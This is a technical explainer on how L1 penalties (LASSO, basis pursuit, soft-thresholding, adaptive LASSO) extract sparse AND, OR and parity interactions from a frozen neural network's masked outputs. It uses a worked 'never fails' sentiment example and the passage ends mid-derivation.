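# Using L1 penalties to extract a small set of interactions from a trained neural network

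## What an interaction is and what it means to extract one from a network

An interaction is an effect that several inputs to a trained neural network have jointly on its output, beyond what each contributes alone. The inputs may be words in a sentence, patches of an image or parts of a scanned object. Researchers extract interactions to explain an output. They write the output as a sum of effects, each attached to a named group of inputs, and look for a sum short enough to read. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so researchers need a way to select among them. A common method is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the effects and drives most of them to exactly zero.

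Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as the running example in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in long inputs. A sentiment classifier gives the sentence a positive score. Without "never", the score turns negative because the sentence becomes a complaint. The praise comes from "never" and "fails" together, since neither word is praise by itself. Explanation methods that assign one score to each word miss this joint effect, and Kang and colleagues show such methods assigning positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails" separately.

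*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives a statistical definition of interaction that predates neural networks. A function contains an interaction among a set of variables if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one variable of the set. By this definition, x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but x₁x₂ and sin(x₁ + x₂) do, even though the sine function doesn't multiply the variables.

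### Masks and the value function

Measuring the joint effect of several inputs requires removing some of them, but most networks have no way to represent a missing word. Researchers instead substitute a value meant to carry no information. Let N be the set of n input variables. A mask keeps a subset S of N and sets every other variable to a fixed baseline value. The baseline depends on the type of input. Kang and colleagues replace a word with the model's own mask token. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replace the word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside a language model, with a baseline vector. For images they overwrite a block of features in an early layer of the network, and for three-dimensional point clouds they move all the points of a part to the centre of the cloud.

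The value function v(S) is the network's output, as a single number, when only the variables in S are kept. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of a class (the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) or the log odds. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan et al., 2026) uses the log odds of the next word, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the language model gives to that word. For a longer generated answer, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) instead uses the perplexity of the model's original answer, which measures how poorly the model predicts that text when part of the prompt is removed.

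From here on, we use only v, a table with one number from the network for each mask. The table is specific to one input, one output and one choice of baseline, and changing any of these may change the interactions. It may also cover only part of the input. Lou and colleagues pick ten words from each prompt and leave the rest in place as a fixed background, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks and requires one run of the model for each. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that the result of this kind of set-up accounts only for the interplay of the selected variables.

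### AND interactions and exact reconstruction

An AND interaction is an effect added to the output only when every variable in a set S is present. Its size is

I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L),

where |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the order of the interaction. Game theorists know this quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, and in combinatorics it is a Möbius coefficient. The alternating signs remove from v(S) whatever the smaller subsets of S already account for. For one variable the formula gives v({1}) − v(∅), the change when that variable appears in an otherwise blank input. For two it gives v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

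Return to "never fails", keep the other four words of the sentence fixed, and suppose the following scores (the numbers are invented). With both words masked the classifier's output is 0.5. With only "never" kept it is −1, with only "fails" kept −2, and with both kept 3. Then

- I(∅) = 0.5
- I({never}) = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5
- I({fails}) = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5
- I({never, fails}) = 3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5

Each word alone lowers the score, and the pair raises it by far more. The four effects sum to 3, the score of the full sentence.

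The misleading single-word scores follow from the same numbers. The Shapley value, a widely used way of crediting an outcome to individual players or variables, splits every AND effect equally among the members of its set. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) traces this result to Harsanyi's 1963 paper. "Never" therefore receives −1.5 + 3.25 = 1.75, and "fails" receives −2.5 + 3.25 = 0.75. Because both values are positive, a reader who sees only them cannot tell that either word would hurt the score without the other.

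That the effects summed to the right total was no accident of the numbers. For any mask T, the AND interactions that T triggers are those whose sets lie inside T, and their effects always add up to v(T). To see why, write out the sum of I(S) over all S ⊆ T and collect the terms by L:

Σ over S ⊆ T of I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ T of v(L) × [Σ over S with L ⊆ S ⊆ T of (−1)^(|S|−|L|)].

Let m = |T| − |L|. There are "m choose j" sets S that contain L and j further variables from T, so the bracket equals the sum of (−1)^j times "m choose j" for j from 0 to m. By the binomial theorem, this is (1 − 1)^m, which is zero whenever m is at least 1. The only nonzero bracket is the one for L = T, which equals 1, so the sum is v(T). Chen and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both give this proof. The AND effects are also the only numbers with this property, because v(∅) determines I(∅), the one-variable masks then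 determine the one-variable effects, and so on for larger sets.

The proof does not depend on v coming from a neural network. Even a table of random numbers can be reproduced exactly from its AND effects. Reconstructing v from the complete list of effects only rewrites it in a different notation, so it gives no evidence about how the network works. Any empirical evidence has to come from how few of the effects are needed.

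"Interaction" means different things in the statistical literature and in work on AND effects. As Tsang and colleagues use the term, if three variables interact, so does every pair among them. An AND effect instead counts only what a set of variables adds beyond its smaller subsets. For the product x₁x₂x₃, the effect of {1,2,3} is 1 and the effect of {1,2} is 0, even though x₁ and x₂ interact in Tsang and colleagues' sense. The AND list also includes single variables as interactions of order one, which statisticians would call main effects.

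### OR interactions and parity coefficients

Some groups of words are interchangeable. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", an example from Li and Zhang, either adjective is enough to make the review negative, and the second adds little. An OR interaction is an effect added when at least one variable in S is present. For non-empty S its size is

I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L),

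where N∖L is the set of variables left after removing L. The formula works from the full input downwards, while the AND formula works from the blank input upwards. For a single variable it gives v(N) − v(N∖{1}), the loss when that variable disappears from the intact sentence. Chen and colleagues note that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of "masked" and "present" exchanged. The reconstruction is exact here as well: v(T) equals v(∅) plus the OR effects of all sets that share at least one variable with T.

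The third vocabulary comes from Fourier analysis. A parity term for a set T takes the value +1 when an even number of the variables in T are present and −1 when the number is odd, so its sign flips with each variable of T that appears. The weight of that term, the parity or Fourier coefficient, is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over S ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| v(S),

and the output comes back as v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| F(T). O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that the 2ⁿ parity functions form an orthonormal basis: the average product of two different parity functions over all inputs is zero, and the average square of each is one. Every function of n two-valued variables therefore has exactly one expansion in them.

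A parity coefficient is harder to read than an AND effect, because its term never switches off; it contributes to every mask, with one sign or the other. It has a compensating advantage. Each F(T) is an average over all 2ⁿ masks, so an error in one output shifts it by only 1/2ⁿ of that error. The same error enters at full size into every AND effect whose set contains the variables kept by that mask. (Papers differ on whether S lists the kept or the removed variables. Butler and colleagues list the kept ones, Kang and colleagues the removed ones. The switch reverses the sign of every parity coefficient of odd order and leaves the absolute values alone, so an L1 penalty comes out the same.)

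### One function, more or fewer terms

The function "x₁ or x₂" is 1 when at least one variable is present and 0 when both are masked. The AND formula gives I({1}) = 1, I({2}) = 1 and I({1,2}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The interaction of −1 corrects for counting the output twice when both variables are present. The OR formula gives I_or({1}) = 1 − 1 = 0, I_or({2}) = 1 − 1 = 0 and I_or({1,2}) = −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1.

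| Variables kept | v | Sum of triggered AND effects | Sum of triggered OR effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions match the function at every mask. The OR form has one term, with absolute value 1, while the other has three terms whose absolute values sum to 3. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the OR form if both forms were available.

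The gap grows quickly with the number of variables. "At least one of ten variables is present" is a single OR interaction, but writing it with AND terms takes all 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with an effect of 1 or −1. Conversely, "all ten are present" is a single AND interaction but takes 1,023 OR terms. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is present" takes three AND terms (with effects 1, 1 and −2) or three OR terms (−1, −1 and 2), but only one parity term besides the constant. Mixing kinds of term can also take fewer terms than using one kind alone. Chen and colleagues construct a function of five variables that takes six AND terms, or three AND terms and one OR term. A count of interactions therefore means little unless the reader knows which kinds of term the method allowed.

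In any of the vocabularies, the complete list has 2ⁿ entries, one for each subset of the variables. Ten variables give 1,024 AND effects, plus another 1,024 if OR effects are included, and twenty give more than a million of each. The complete list contains as many numbers as the table of outputs it came from, so it is no easier to understand. It can serve as an explanation only if most entries are zero or small enough to drop. This does seem to happen. Zhang and colleagues fitted AND and OR effects to image classifiers and language models with ten variables per input, and to a point-cloud classifier with nine. The average number of salient interactions per input, meaning those whose absolute size exceeded a stated threshold, ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model. However, the fit used an L1 objective that favours sparse lists, which is a reason to ask what the penalty acts on.

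### Weights, coefficients and auxiliary quantities

In papers on this topic, the "parameters" being learned can be any of three kinds of number. The first is the network's weights, which were fixed when its training ended. The second is the coefficients of the surrogate, the simple function that stands in for the network and explains it. These coefficients are AND effects, OR effects or parity coefficients. The third is the auxiliary quantities that some fitting procedures adjust during optimisation but that are not part of the finished explanation.

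Methods that extract AND and OR interactions together leave the network frozen and penalise the explanation's coefficients, but their optimisers often adjust auxiliary numbers rather than the coefficients directly. Chen and colleagues use one adjustable number γ for each mask, which sets how v(T) is divided between the AND and OR terms. Li and Zhang call this number p. Once the γ values are fixed, the formulas above determine every effect, so the optimiser searches for the γ values that minimise the sum of the absolute effects. The γ values themselves are not penalised. Lou and colleagues also learn a small error allowance for each mask, which they keep within 1% of the gap between the model's outputs on the full and blank inputs. For ten words, their optimiser thus adjusts 2,048 auxiliary numbers to shrink 2,048 effects.

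Regression on parity terms has no such intermediate layer, so the L1 penalty applies directly to the coefficients being fitted. Kang and colleagues write the problem as minimising the squared mismatch between network and surrogate, summed over masks, plus λ times the sum of the absolute parity coefficients. This is the LASSO, least-squares regression with an L1 penalty of strength λ. Statisticians have long used it to fit listed interaction terms directly to data, without a network, and Tsang and colleagues survey that work. The coefficients there describe the data, whereas in extraction they describe a network's responses to masks, including its errors.

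Another family of methods finds interactions by examining the network's internals. Neural Interaction Detection, which Tsang and colleagues describe in the same survey, traces strong weights from several inputs to a shared hidden unit and takes this as a sign that those inputs interact. In this setting, an L1 penalty applies to the network's weights during training, so it changes the network that the researcher then examines.

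When the network is frozen, a coefficient doesn't correspond to a specific part of it. Zhang and colleagues stress that the interactions they extract belong to the network as a whole, not to any particular neuron. Butler and colleagues describe their method as a way to answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave how the model computes with those inputs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. An effect of 6.5 for "never fails" would describe how the classifier's score changes when the two words are added or removed, and two networks with quite different internals could have the same effect.

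## Why an L1 penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero

Once a researcher has run a frozen network on a set of masks, finding a short list of interactions becomes a regression problem. Let vᵢ be the network's output at mask i, and let xᵢⱼ be the value of term j at that mask: 1 or 0 for an AND or OR term, +1 or −1 for a parity term. The LASSO picks the coefficients bⱼ that minimise

½ Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼbⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

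The L1 penalty, the second part, usually leaves out the surrogate's constant term.

Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, instead minimised the squared error subject to a limit t on the sum of absolute coefficients. Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, explains that the two forms are equivalent, in that any solution for a limit t is also a solution for some λ, although the matching λ depends on the data. Constant factors also vary between papers. Kang and colleagues omit the ½, so their λ must be twice as large to have the same effect.

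Statisticians in 1996 had two standard ways to improve on least squares. Best-subset selection keeps some predictors and drops the rest, which gives a readable model, but small changes in the data can produce a very different one. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero. Robert Tibshirani proposed the LASSO to get models that are both readable and stable.

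### One coefficient at a time

Take a single coefficient b whose best value without any penalty is a, and minimise ½(b − a)² + λ|b|.

- For positive b, the slope is b − a + λ, which is zero at b = a − λ. That point is positive only if a > λ.
- For negative b, the slope is b − a − λ, which is zero at b = a + λ. That point is negative only if a < −λ.
- If a lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises in both directions from b = 0, so the minimum is exactly there.

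In one formula, b = sign(a)·max(|a| − λ, 0). Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding.

An L1 penalty sets coefficients to exactly zero because |b| has a corner at zero. Moving b from zero towards a by a small amount d improves the fit by about |a|d and adds λd to the penalty. If |a| is smaller than λ, even a tiny move adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, so b stays at zero. A squared penalty would add only λd², which for nonzero a is less than |a|d when d is small enough. It therefore gives b = a/(1 + 2λ), which is closer to zero than a but not zero.

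By contrast, a penalty can add a fixed λ for any non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. Setting b = 0 then gives a fitting error of a²/2, while setting b = a gives no error but a penalty of λ. The best choice is to keep a unchanged if |a| exceeds √(2λ) and to set b to zero otherwise.

These formulas solve the full problem when the terms are parity terms and the researcher has run all 2ⁿ masks. Because different parity functions have an average product of zero, half the average squared mismatch splits into a separate piece for each term,

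½ × average over S of (v(S) − surrogate(S))² = ½ Σ over T of (F(T) − b_T)²,

and soft-thresholding each Fourier coefficient F(T) gives the LASSO solution. (If the objective sums the squared mismatches instead of averaging them, the threshold is λ/2ⁿ.)

In the invented "never fails" example, the output is 0.5 with both words masked, −1 with only "never" present, −2 with only "fails" present and 3 with both present. The constant term is 0.125, and the first column of numbers below gives the other parity coefficients. The count penalty has a smaller λ here so that its threshold is also 0.5.

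| Parity term | No penalty | L1, λ = 0.5 | Squared, λ = 0.5 | Count, λ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.875 | −0.375 | −0.438 | −0.875 |
| fails | −0.375 | 0 | −0.188 | 0 |
| never, fails | 1.625 | 1.125 | 0.813 | 1.625 |

On this table the count penalty looks best, since it drops the weakest term and leaves the others unchanged. It is also easy to compute here, because the terms do not overlap and the best set of k terms is the k largest. With AND or OR terms, or with only some of the masks, the value of one term depends on which others are in the sum, so in general the search has to consider whole sets. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 effects out of 1,024. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, note that finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm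 solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

The L1 problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one and standard optimisers can find it. Ryan Tibshirani considers penalties built from the p-th powers of the absolute coefficients. Only p = 1 gives both exact zeros, which require p ≤ 1, and convexity, which requires p ≥ 1. Bruckstein and colleagues describe the L1 problem as, in some sense, the closest convex problem to minimising the number of nonzero coefficients. They also show that the two problems have the same solution when a sufficiently sparse exact solution exists and the terms are only weakly correlated.

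Noise is another reason, besides computation, to prefer an L1 penalty to counting nonzero coefficients. Ryan Tibshirani cites later work in which best-subset selection did poorly unless the signal was very strong relative to the noise. This probably matters less for extraction, because a frozen network usually returns the same output each time it receives the same mask. But the terms missing from the surrogate still leave an error that can act like noise.

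### The condition for staying at zero

When terms overlap, no formula gives each coefficient separately, but every LASSO solution satisfies a simple condition. Let rᵢ be the residual at mask i, the network's output minus the surrogate's, and let cⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ. This is the correlation of term j with the residual, up to scaling. At a solution,

- cⱼ = λ if bⱼ is positive,
- cⱼ = −λ if bⱼ is negative,
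- cⱼ lies between −λ and λ if bⱼ is zero.

A coefficient stays at zero as long as its term could explain only a little of the surrogate's remaining error. The condition also gives the smallest λ that sets every coefficient to zero. With no terms in the surrogate, the residual is the output minus the constant, so this λ equals the largest absolute correlation between a term and that residual.

The L1 column of the table passes this check. Its surrogate gives 0.875, −0.625, −1.375 and 1.625 for the four masks, in the order used above, and the residuals are −0.375, −0.375, −0.625 and 1.375. The product of the residual and the "never" term averages −0.5 over the masks, and the product with the pair term averages 0.5, so both are exactly at the threshold in magnitude. The average for "fails" is −0.375, which is below the threshold in magnitude, so its coefficient stays at zero.

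AND terms for large sets have more difficulty exceeding the same λ. With ten words and all 1,024 masks, a single word is present in 512 masks, so its correlation sums 512 residuals. All ten words are present in only one mask, so the ten-word term enters only if the residual at that mask exceeds λ. A LASSO fit on raw AND terms may therefore find few high-order interactions partly because of how it codes the terms. Robert Tibshirani assumed that every predictor was first rescaled to mean zero and variance one, which puts the terms on the same scale. Parity terms already have mean zero and variance one over the full set of masks.

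The standard picture of the LASSO uses the version with a limit t. With two coefficients as the axes of a plane, the fits with equal squared error form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the limit |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ t is a square with its corners on the axes. The LASSO solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square. This point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero, because ellipses approaching from a range of directions can first touch the square at the same corner. A limit on the sum of squares gives a disc instead, which has no corners, so the ellipse touches it on an axis only by coincidence. With more coefficients, the square becomes a solid with corners, edges and faces, many of which have several coordinates equal to zero.

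### Zeros from an exact fit

Methods that extract AND and OR effects together require the surrogate to match the network at every mask, exactly or within a small tolerance. With an exact match, the squared error is zero, so λ has no effect and the problem becomes minimising Σⱼ |bⱼ| subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼbⱼ = vᵢ for every mask i. Since there are more terms than masks, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit, and the method chooses one with the smallest L1 norm.

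The function "x₁ or x₂" shows how this happens when four terms are allowed: x₁ alone, x₂ alone, the AND of both and the OR of both. At every mask, x₁ + x₂ equals the AND term plus the OR term, so for any number s the coefficients s, s, −s and 1 − s reproduce the function exactly. The sum of their absolute values is 3|s| + |1 − s|. This sum is piecewise linear in s, with corners at s = 0 and s = 1, and is smallest at s = 0, where only the OR term remains. Minimising the sum of squares, 3s² + (1 − s)², instead gives s = ¼, which makes all four coefficients non-zero.

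Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, used the same principle to break signals into waveforms chosen from an oversized dictionary. They write each coefficient as a difference of two non-negative numbers, b = u − w, and minimise the sum of all the u and w. The objective and the constraints are then linear, so the problem is a linear program. The allowed solutions form a region with flat sides, and a linear objective reaches its minimum at a corner, or vertex, of that region. At a vertex, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of equations. The problem remains a linear program with a tolerance of the form "within ε at each mask", but the extra inequalities change the limit on non-zero variables.

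Ten words give 1,024 equations and about two thousand AND and OR effects, so this argument still allows an exact fit to need 1,024 effects. Chen, Donoho and Saunders add that in the generic case, the number of non-zero coefficients equals the number of equations. Random outputs would therefore typically need about half of the effects. If an exact fit to a network needs only a few dozen, that must be because of the network's outputs. Counts of salient interactions, like those of Zhang and colleagues, are weaker evidence that so few are needed, because they leave out small effects that may not be zero.

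The simplex method reaches the solution vertex by moving from one vertex to the next, replacing one term in the solution at each step, so its zeros are exact throughout. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region and only approach the boundary, so many of their coefficients are tiny but non-zero until a final step sets them to zero. The program is a manageable size for ten words, since the largest problem that Chen, Donoho and Saunders mention in their abstract had 8,192 equations and 212,992 variables. Twenty words would give more than a million equations.

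### Why gradient descent misses zero

The penalty makes zeros optimal, but an optimiser may still not reach them exactly. Gradient descent moves each coefficient a small step against the slope of the objective. The slope of λ|b| is λ when b is positive, −λ when b is negative, and undefined at zero, so a coefficient that should be zero keeps stepping over it.

When a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the solution is b = 0. Starting from b = 0.010, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives −0.011, 0.070, 0.043, 0.019, −0.003 and 0.077. Smaller steps shrink the swings but don't end them. *Flexible, Non-Parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2020) describes two common workarounds, neither of which produces exact zeros: defining the slope at zero to be zero, or replacing |b| with a smooth curve such as √(b² + ε), where ε is here a small constant.

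The simplest fix is to delete every coefficient whose magnitude is below a chosen cut-off once the optimiser stops. The number of coefficients left then depends on the cut-off as well as on λ, and Allerbo and Jörnsten object that the cut-off needs tuning too.

Coordinate descent avoids the problem by changing one coefficient at a time. With the others fixed, the objective reduces to the one-coefficient case, which soft-thresholding solves exactly. The method cycles through the coefficients until none changes. Any coefficient whose correlation with the remaining residual is below λ becomes exactly zero.

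Proximal gradient descent updates all the coefficients together. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared error alone, which moves b to some value c, and then applies

b ← sign(c)·max(|c| − ηλ, 0),

where η is the step size. In the example, the gradient step takes b from 0.010 to 0.039. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so b becomes 0. The next gradient step moves it to 0.03, the threshold returns it to 0, and it stays there. A coefficient at zero is not out for good, however. If other coefficients change and its term begins to explain more of the residual, a gradient step can carry it past the threshold again. A final cut-off offers no such second chance.

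A recent use of this update comes from materials science. Geisler, Jailin and Baranger (2026), in *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity*, train a network to predict the energy stored in a stretched elastic material from a few numbers that describe the deformation. The network adds up several "modes", each a product of functions of one variable. A separate small subnetwork learns each function, and a non-negative weight W, the amplitude, scales its output. The L1 penalty applies to these amplitudes. They are the network's own weights, so this is a different case from fitting a surrogate to a frozen network, but the arithmetic is the same. After each gradient step, Geisler and colleagues apply

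W ← max(0, W − λη).

This is soft-thresholding for a number that cannot be negative. When W reaches zero, the subnetwork outputs zero at every deformation, so its factor in the product becomes one and the mode no longer depends on that variable.

Unlike the textbook version, their procedure also keeps the L1 penalty in the training loss, so the gradient step reduces W before the threshold reduces it again. This would double the penalty in plain gradient descent, but they use Adam, which rescales each gradient and carries momentum over from earlier steps, so the effective strength is harder to state. Allerbo and Jörnsten consider proximal gradient descent incompatible with momentum-based optimisers like Adam, and their own method trains with a standard optimiser first and saves the proximal steps for a last stage. Geisler and colleagues instead finish with L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that enforces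 W ≥ 0 directly and can set an amplitude to exactly zero.

*LassoNet*, by Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), had earlier combined the two steps to select a network's input features. Its proximal step jointly updates each input's direct connection to the output and that input's first-layer weights. When the direct connection reaches zero, a constraint forces the first-layer weights to zero too, so the network no longer uses the input.

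### Shrinkage and the adaptive LASSO

Soft-thresholding also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. In the table, the pair term falls from 1.625 to 1.125 and "never" goes from −0.875 to −0.375. The surrogate therefore scores the full sentence at 1.625, while the classifier scores it at 3. Keeping the same two terms at full size would give 2.625, so shrinkage accounts for 1 of the 1.375 error and dropping "fails" for the other 0.375. Weaker terms shrink proportionally more, by 57% for "never" and 31% for the pair term. A reader who takes the L1 coefficients as effect sizes would underestimate both effects and think the pair term is three times as large as "never", when it is only about 1.9 times as large without the penalty. One remedy is to refit the surviving terms without the penalty.

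This happens because the optimality condition keeps each surviving term's correlation with the residual at exactly λ in absolute value, so the surrogate always leaves part of that term's effect unexplained. When terms overlap, the penalty affects their coefficients unequally instead of shrinking each by λ. Ryan Tibshirani shows that the sum of absolute values is always smaller than in a least-squares fit to the same terms, but an individual coefficient can be larger. Robert Tibshirani found that with three or more correlated predictors, a coefficient can even have the opposite sign from its value in the full least-squares fit. An explanation would then show an effect that raises the output as one that lowers it.

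Shrinking coefficients does not necessarily lead to a worse choice of variables. Robert Tibshirani used eight clinical measurements to predict prostate-specific antigen levels in men awaiting prostate surgery. The LASSO and best-subset selection kept the same three measurements. Compared with the full least-squares fit, the LASSO's coefficients for these measurements were smaller, while those from subset selection tended to be larger.

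The adaptive LASSO, which Zou (2006) introduced in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, reduces the shrinkage by penalising large coefficients less. It starts from an initial estimate b̂ⱼ, for example from least squares, and replaces the penalty with

λ Σⱼ |bⱼ| / |b̂ⱼ|^γ,

where γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. A term with a large initial estimate gets a small penalty, and a term with an estimate near zero gets a very large one. For a single coefficient with b̂ = a, the solution is sign(a)·max(|a| − λ/|a|^γ, 0). With γ = 1 and λ = 0.25, the threshold in the "never fails" example is again 0.5. "Fails" still drops out, but "never" keeps −0.589 and the pair keeps 1.471, and the surrogate's score for the full sentence rises to about 2.18.

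Given the initial estimates, the problem is as easy to solve as the ordinary LASSO. The analyst multiplies each term's column by |b̂ⱼ|^γ, runs a standard LASSO solver and multiplies the resulting coefficients by the same factors. The initial estimates can be harder to compute. If there are fewer masks than terms, least squares has no unique solution, so the estimates must come from another method.

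Zou proved that, with a suitable λ, the adaptive LASSO finds the correct set of terms with probability approaching one as the number of observations grows, and estimates their coefficients as accurately as if the set had been known from the start. The ordinary LASSO cannot always do this. The theorem assumes independent random errors and unlimited data, but a frozen network has at most 2ⁿ masks, and the errors are not random. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the adaptive LASSO for extraction, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will find the correct interactions.

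Allerbo and Jörnsten compared an adaptive penalty with a uniform one, which penalises every weight equally, on a network's own weights. They generated data from a sum of four polynomials, one for each of four inputs, and added a fifth input with no effect. The network's mean test error was 0.04 with the adaptive penalty and 0.13 with the uniform one. The fourth input had a true importance of 2.23, measured as the average absolute slope of the output. Its importance in the trained network was 1.72 with the adaptive penalty and 0.43 with the uniform one. The fifth input had almost no importance with either penalty.

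## Splitting a network's output into AND and OR interactions

Either AND effects or OR effects alone can reproduce all of a network's outputs, so a researcher who wants to use both has to decide how to divide each output between them. In 2023, Li and Zhang proposed choosing the division that gives the smallest sum of absolute effects. Researchers still extract interactions this way in 2026, with small changes.

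### The procedure

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose about ten input variables and a baseline value for each.
2. Run the network on all 2ⁿ masks and store each output v(T).
3. Divide each output into v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T), where γ(T) is an adjustable number, one for each mask. The usual starting value is zero.
4. Compute the AND effects from v_and and the OR effects from v_or.
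5. Change the γ values to lower the sum of the absolute effects, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the sum stops falling.
6. Discard the effects whose absolute size is below a chosen threshold.

In symbols, the problem is to minimise, over all the γ values,

Σ over S ⊆ N of ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| ),

where I_and and I_or are the effects that the earlier formulas give with v_and and v_or in place of v.

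The two effects for the empty set, v_and(∅) and v_or(∅), add up to the surrogate's constant, v(∅). *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes this constant separately and lists only non-empty sets as interactions. The L1 penalties below also leave it out.

The network runs only in step 2, and the later steps are arithmetic on the stored outputs. Li and Zhang write step 4 as multiplication by a fixed matrix whose entries are 0, 1 and −1. They also list a recursive rule that reduces the computation. The AND effect of S together with a further variable i is the effect of S when i is always present, minus the effect of S when i is always masked. Applying this rule to one variable at a time turns a table of 1,024 outputs into 1,024 AND effects with 5,120 subtractions.

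### Why every γ gives the same outputs

At mask T, the AND part receives half of the network's output plus γ(T), and the OR part receives half minus γ(T). Changing γ changes the list of effects but not the surrogate's outputs.

This holds for the AND part because the effects computed from v_and add up to v_and(T) at every mask T, by the earlier binomial argument.

For the OR part, apply the same argument to the missing variables. Let w(L) = v_or(N∖L), the OR part when the variables in L are missing. For non-empty S, I_or(S) is minus the AND effect of S in w. The AND effects of w over all subsets of N∖T add up to w(N∖T), which is v_or(T). Therefore

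v_or(T) = v_or(N) − Σ of I_or(S) over non-empty S ⊆ N∖T.

At T = ∅, the sum runs over every non-empty S. Subtracting that case from the general one gives

v_or(T) = v_or(∅) + Σ of I_or(S) over all S that share a variable with T.

These are exactly the OR effects that T triggers. The two parts add up to ½v(T) + γ(T) + ½v(T) − γ(T) = v(T) for any value of γ(T).

Running the network therefore cannot show which γ is right. Chen and colleagues similarly say that it is exceptionally hard to establish a true division to compare with for a real network. They justify the L1 objective by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually consider the simplest explanation the most faithful. This is an assumption, and a good fit to the network's outputs does not support it, because every division fits equally well.

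For a single variable, the AND effect and the OR effect are the same term, since both appear exactly when that variable is present. Suppose the output is x₁. With γ = 0, the procedure gives an AND effect and an OR effect of ½ each. Their L1 penalty is 1, and no other split makes it smaller, so the optimiser leaves them unchanged. The list then contains the same effect twice at half its size, and the threshold in step 6 could remove both halves of an effect that is large enough to keep. Adding the two halves before applying the threshold avoids this.

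### Three divisions of "x₁ or x₂"

The function "x₁ or x₂" is 0 at the blank mask and 1 at the other three. The table lists the effects of {1}, {2} and {1,2}, in that order, for three choices of γ.

| Division | γ at the three non-blank masks | AND effects | OR effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | ½, ½, −½ | 0, 0, ½ | 2 |
| All AND | ½ | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| All OR | −½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

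The optimiser starts at the equal division. Suppose it changes γ by the same amount g at all three non-blank masks. The L1 penalty is then 3|½ + g| + |½ − g|, which equals 2 + 2g for g between −½ and ½. Lowering g from zero reduces the penalty until g reaches −½, where the AND effects vanish. If g falls below −½, the AND effects return with opposite signs and the penalty rises again.

This only compares divisions in which γ changes equally at the three masks, and the procedure allows a different γ at each one. To prove that no division costs less than 1, consider the full input. It triggers every interaction, AND and OR alike, so the effects of all non-empty sets add up to v(N) − v(∅). The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

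Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)| ≥ |v(N) − v(∅)|, with both sums over non-empty S.

Here the right-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1, and the all-OR division reaches it.

The effects always have the same total, so other effects must cancel any effect that opposes the overall change. If v(N) is larger than v(∅), the L1 norm equals v(N) − v(∅) plus twice the combined size of the negative effects. Minimising the L1 norm therefore minimises cancellation. The norm can reach its lower bound only when some division of the output involves no cancellation.

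Many functions have no such division. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is present" has v(N) = v(∅) = 0, so the bound is zero, but the function is not constant and therefore needs nonzero effects. Its best division is an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1, with an L1 norm of 2, compared with 4 for AND effects alone.

Return to the invented "never fails" example, and let d be the OR effect of the pair. To match all four outputs, the other effects must then be

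- −1.5 − d for "never",
- −2.5 − d for "fails",
- 6.5 + d for the AND of the two words.

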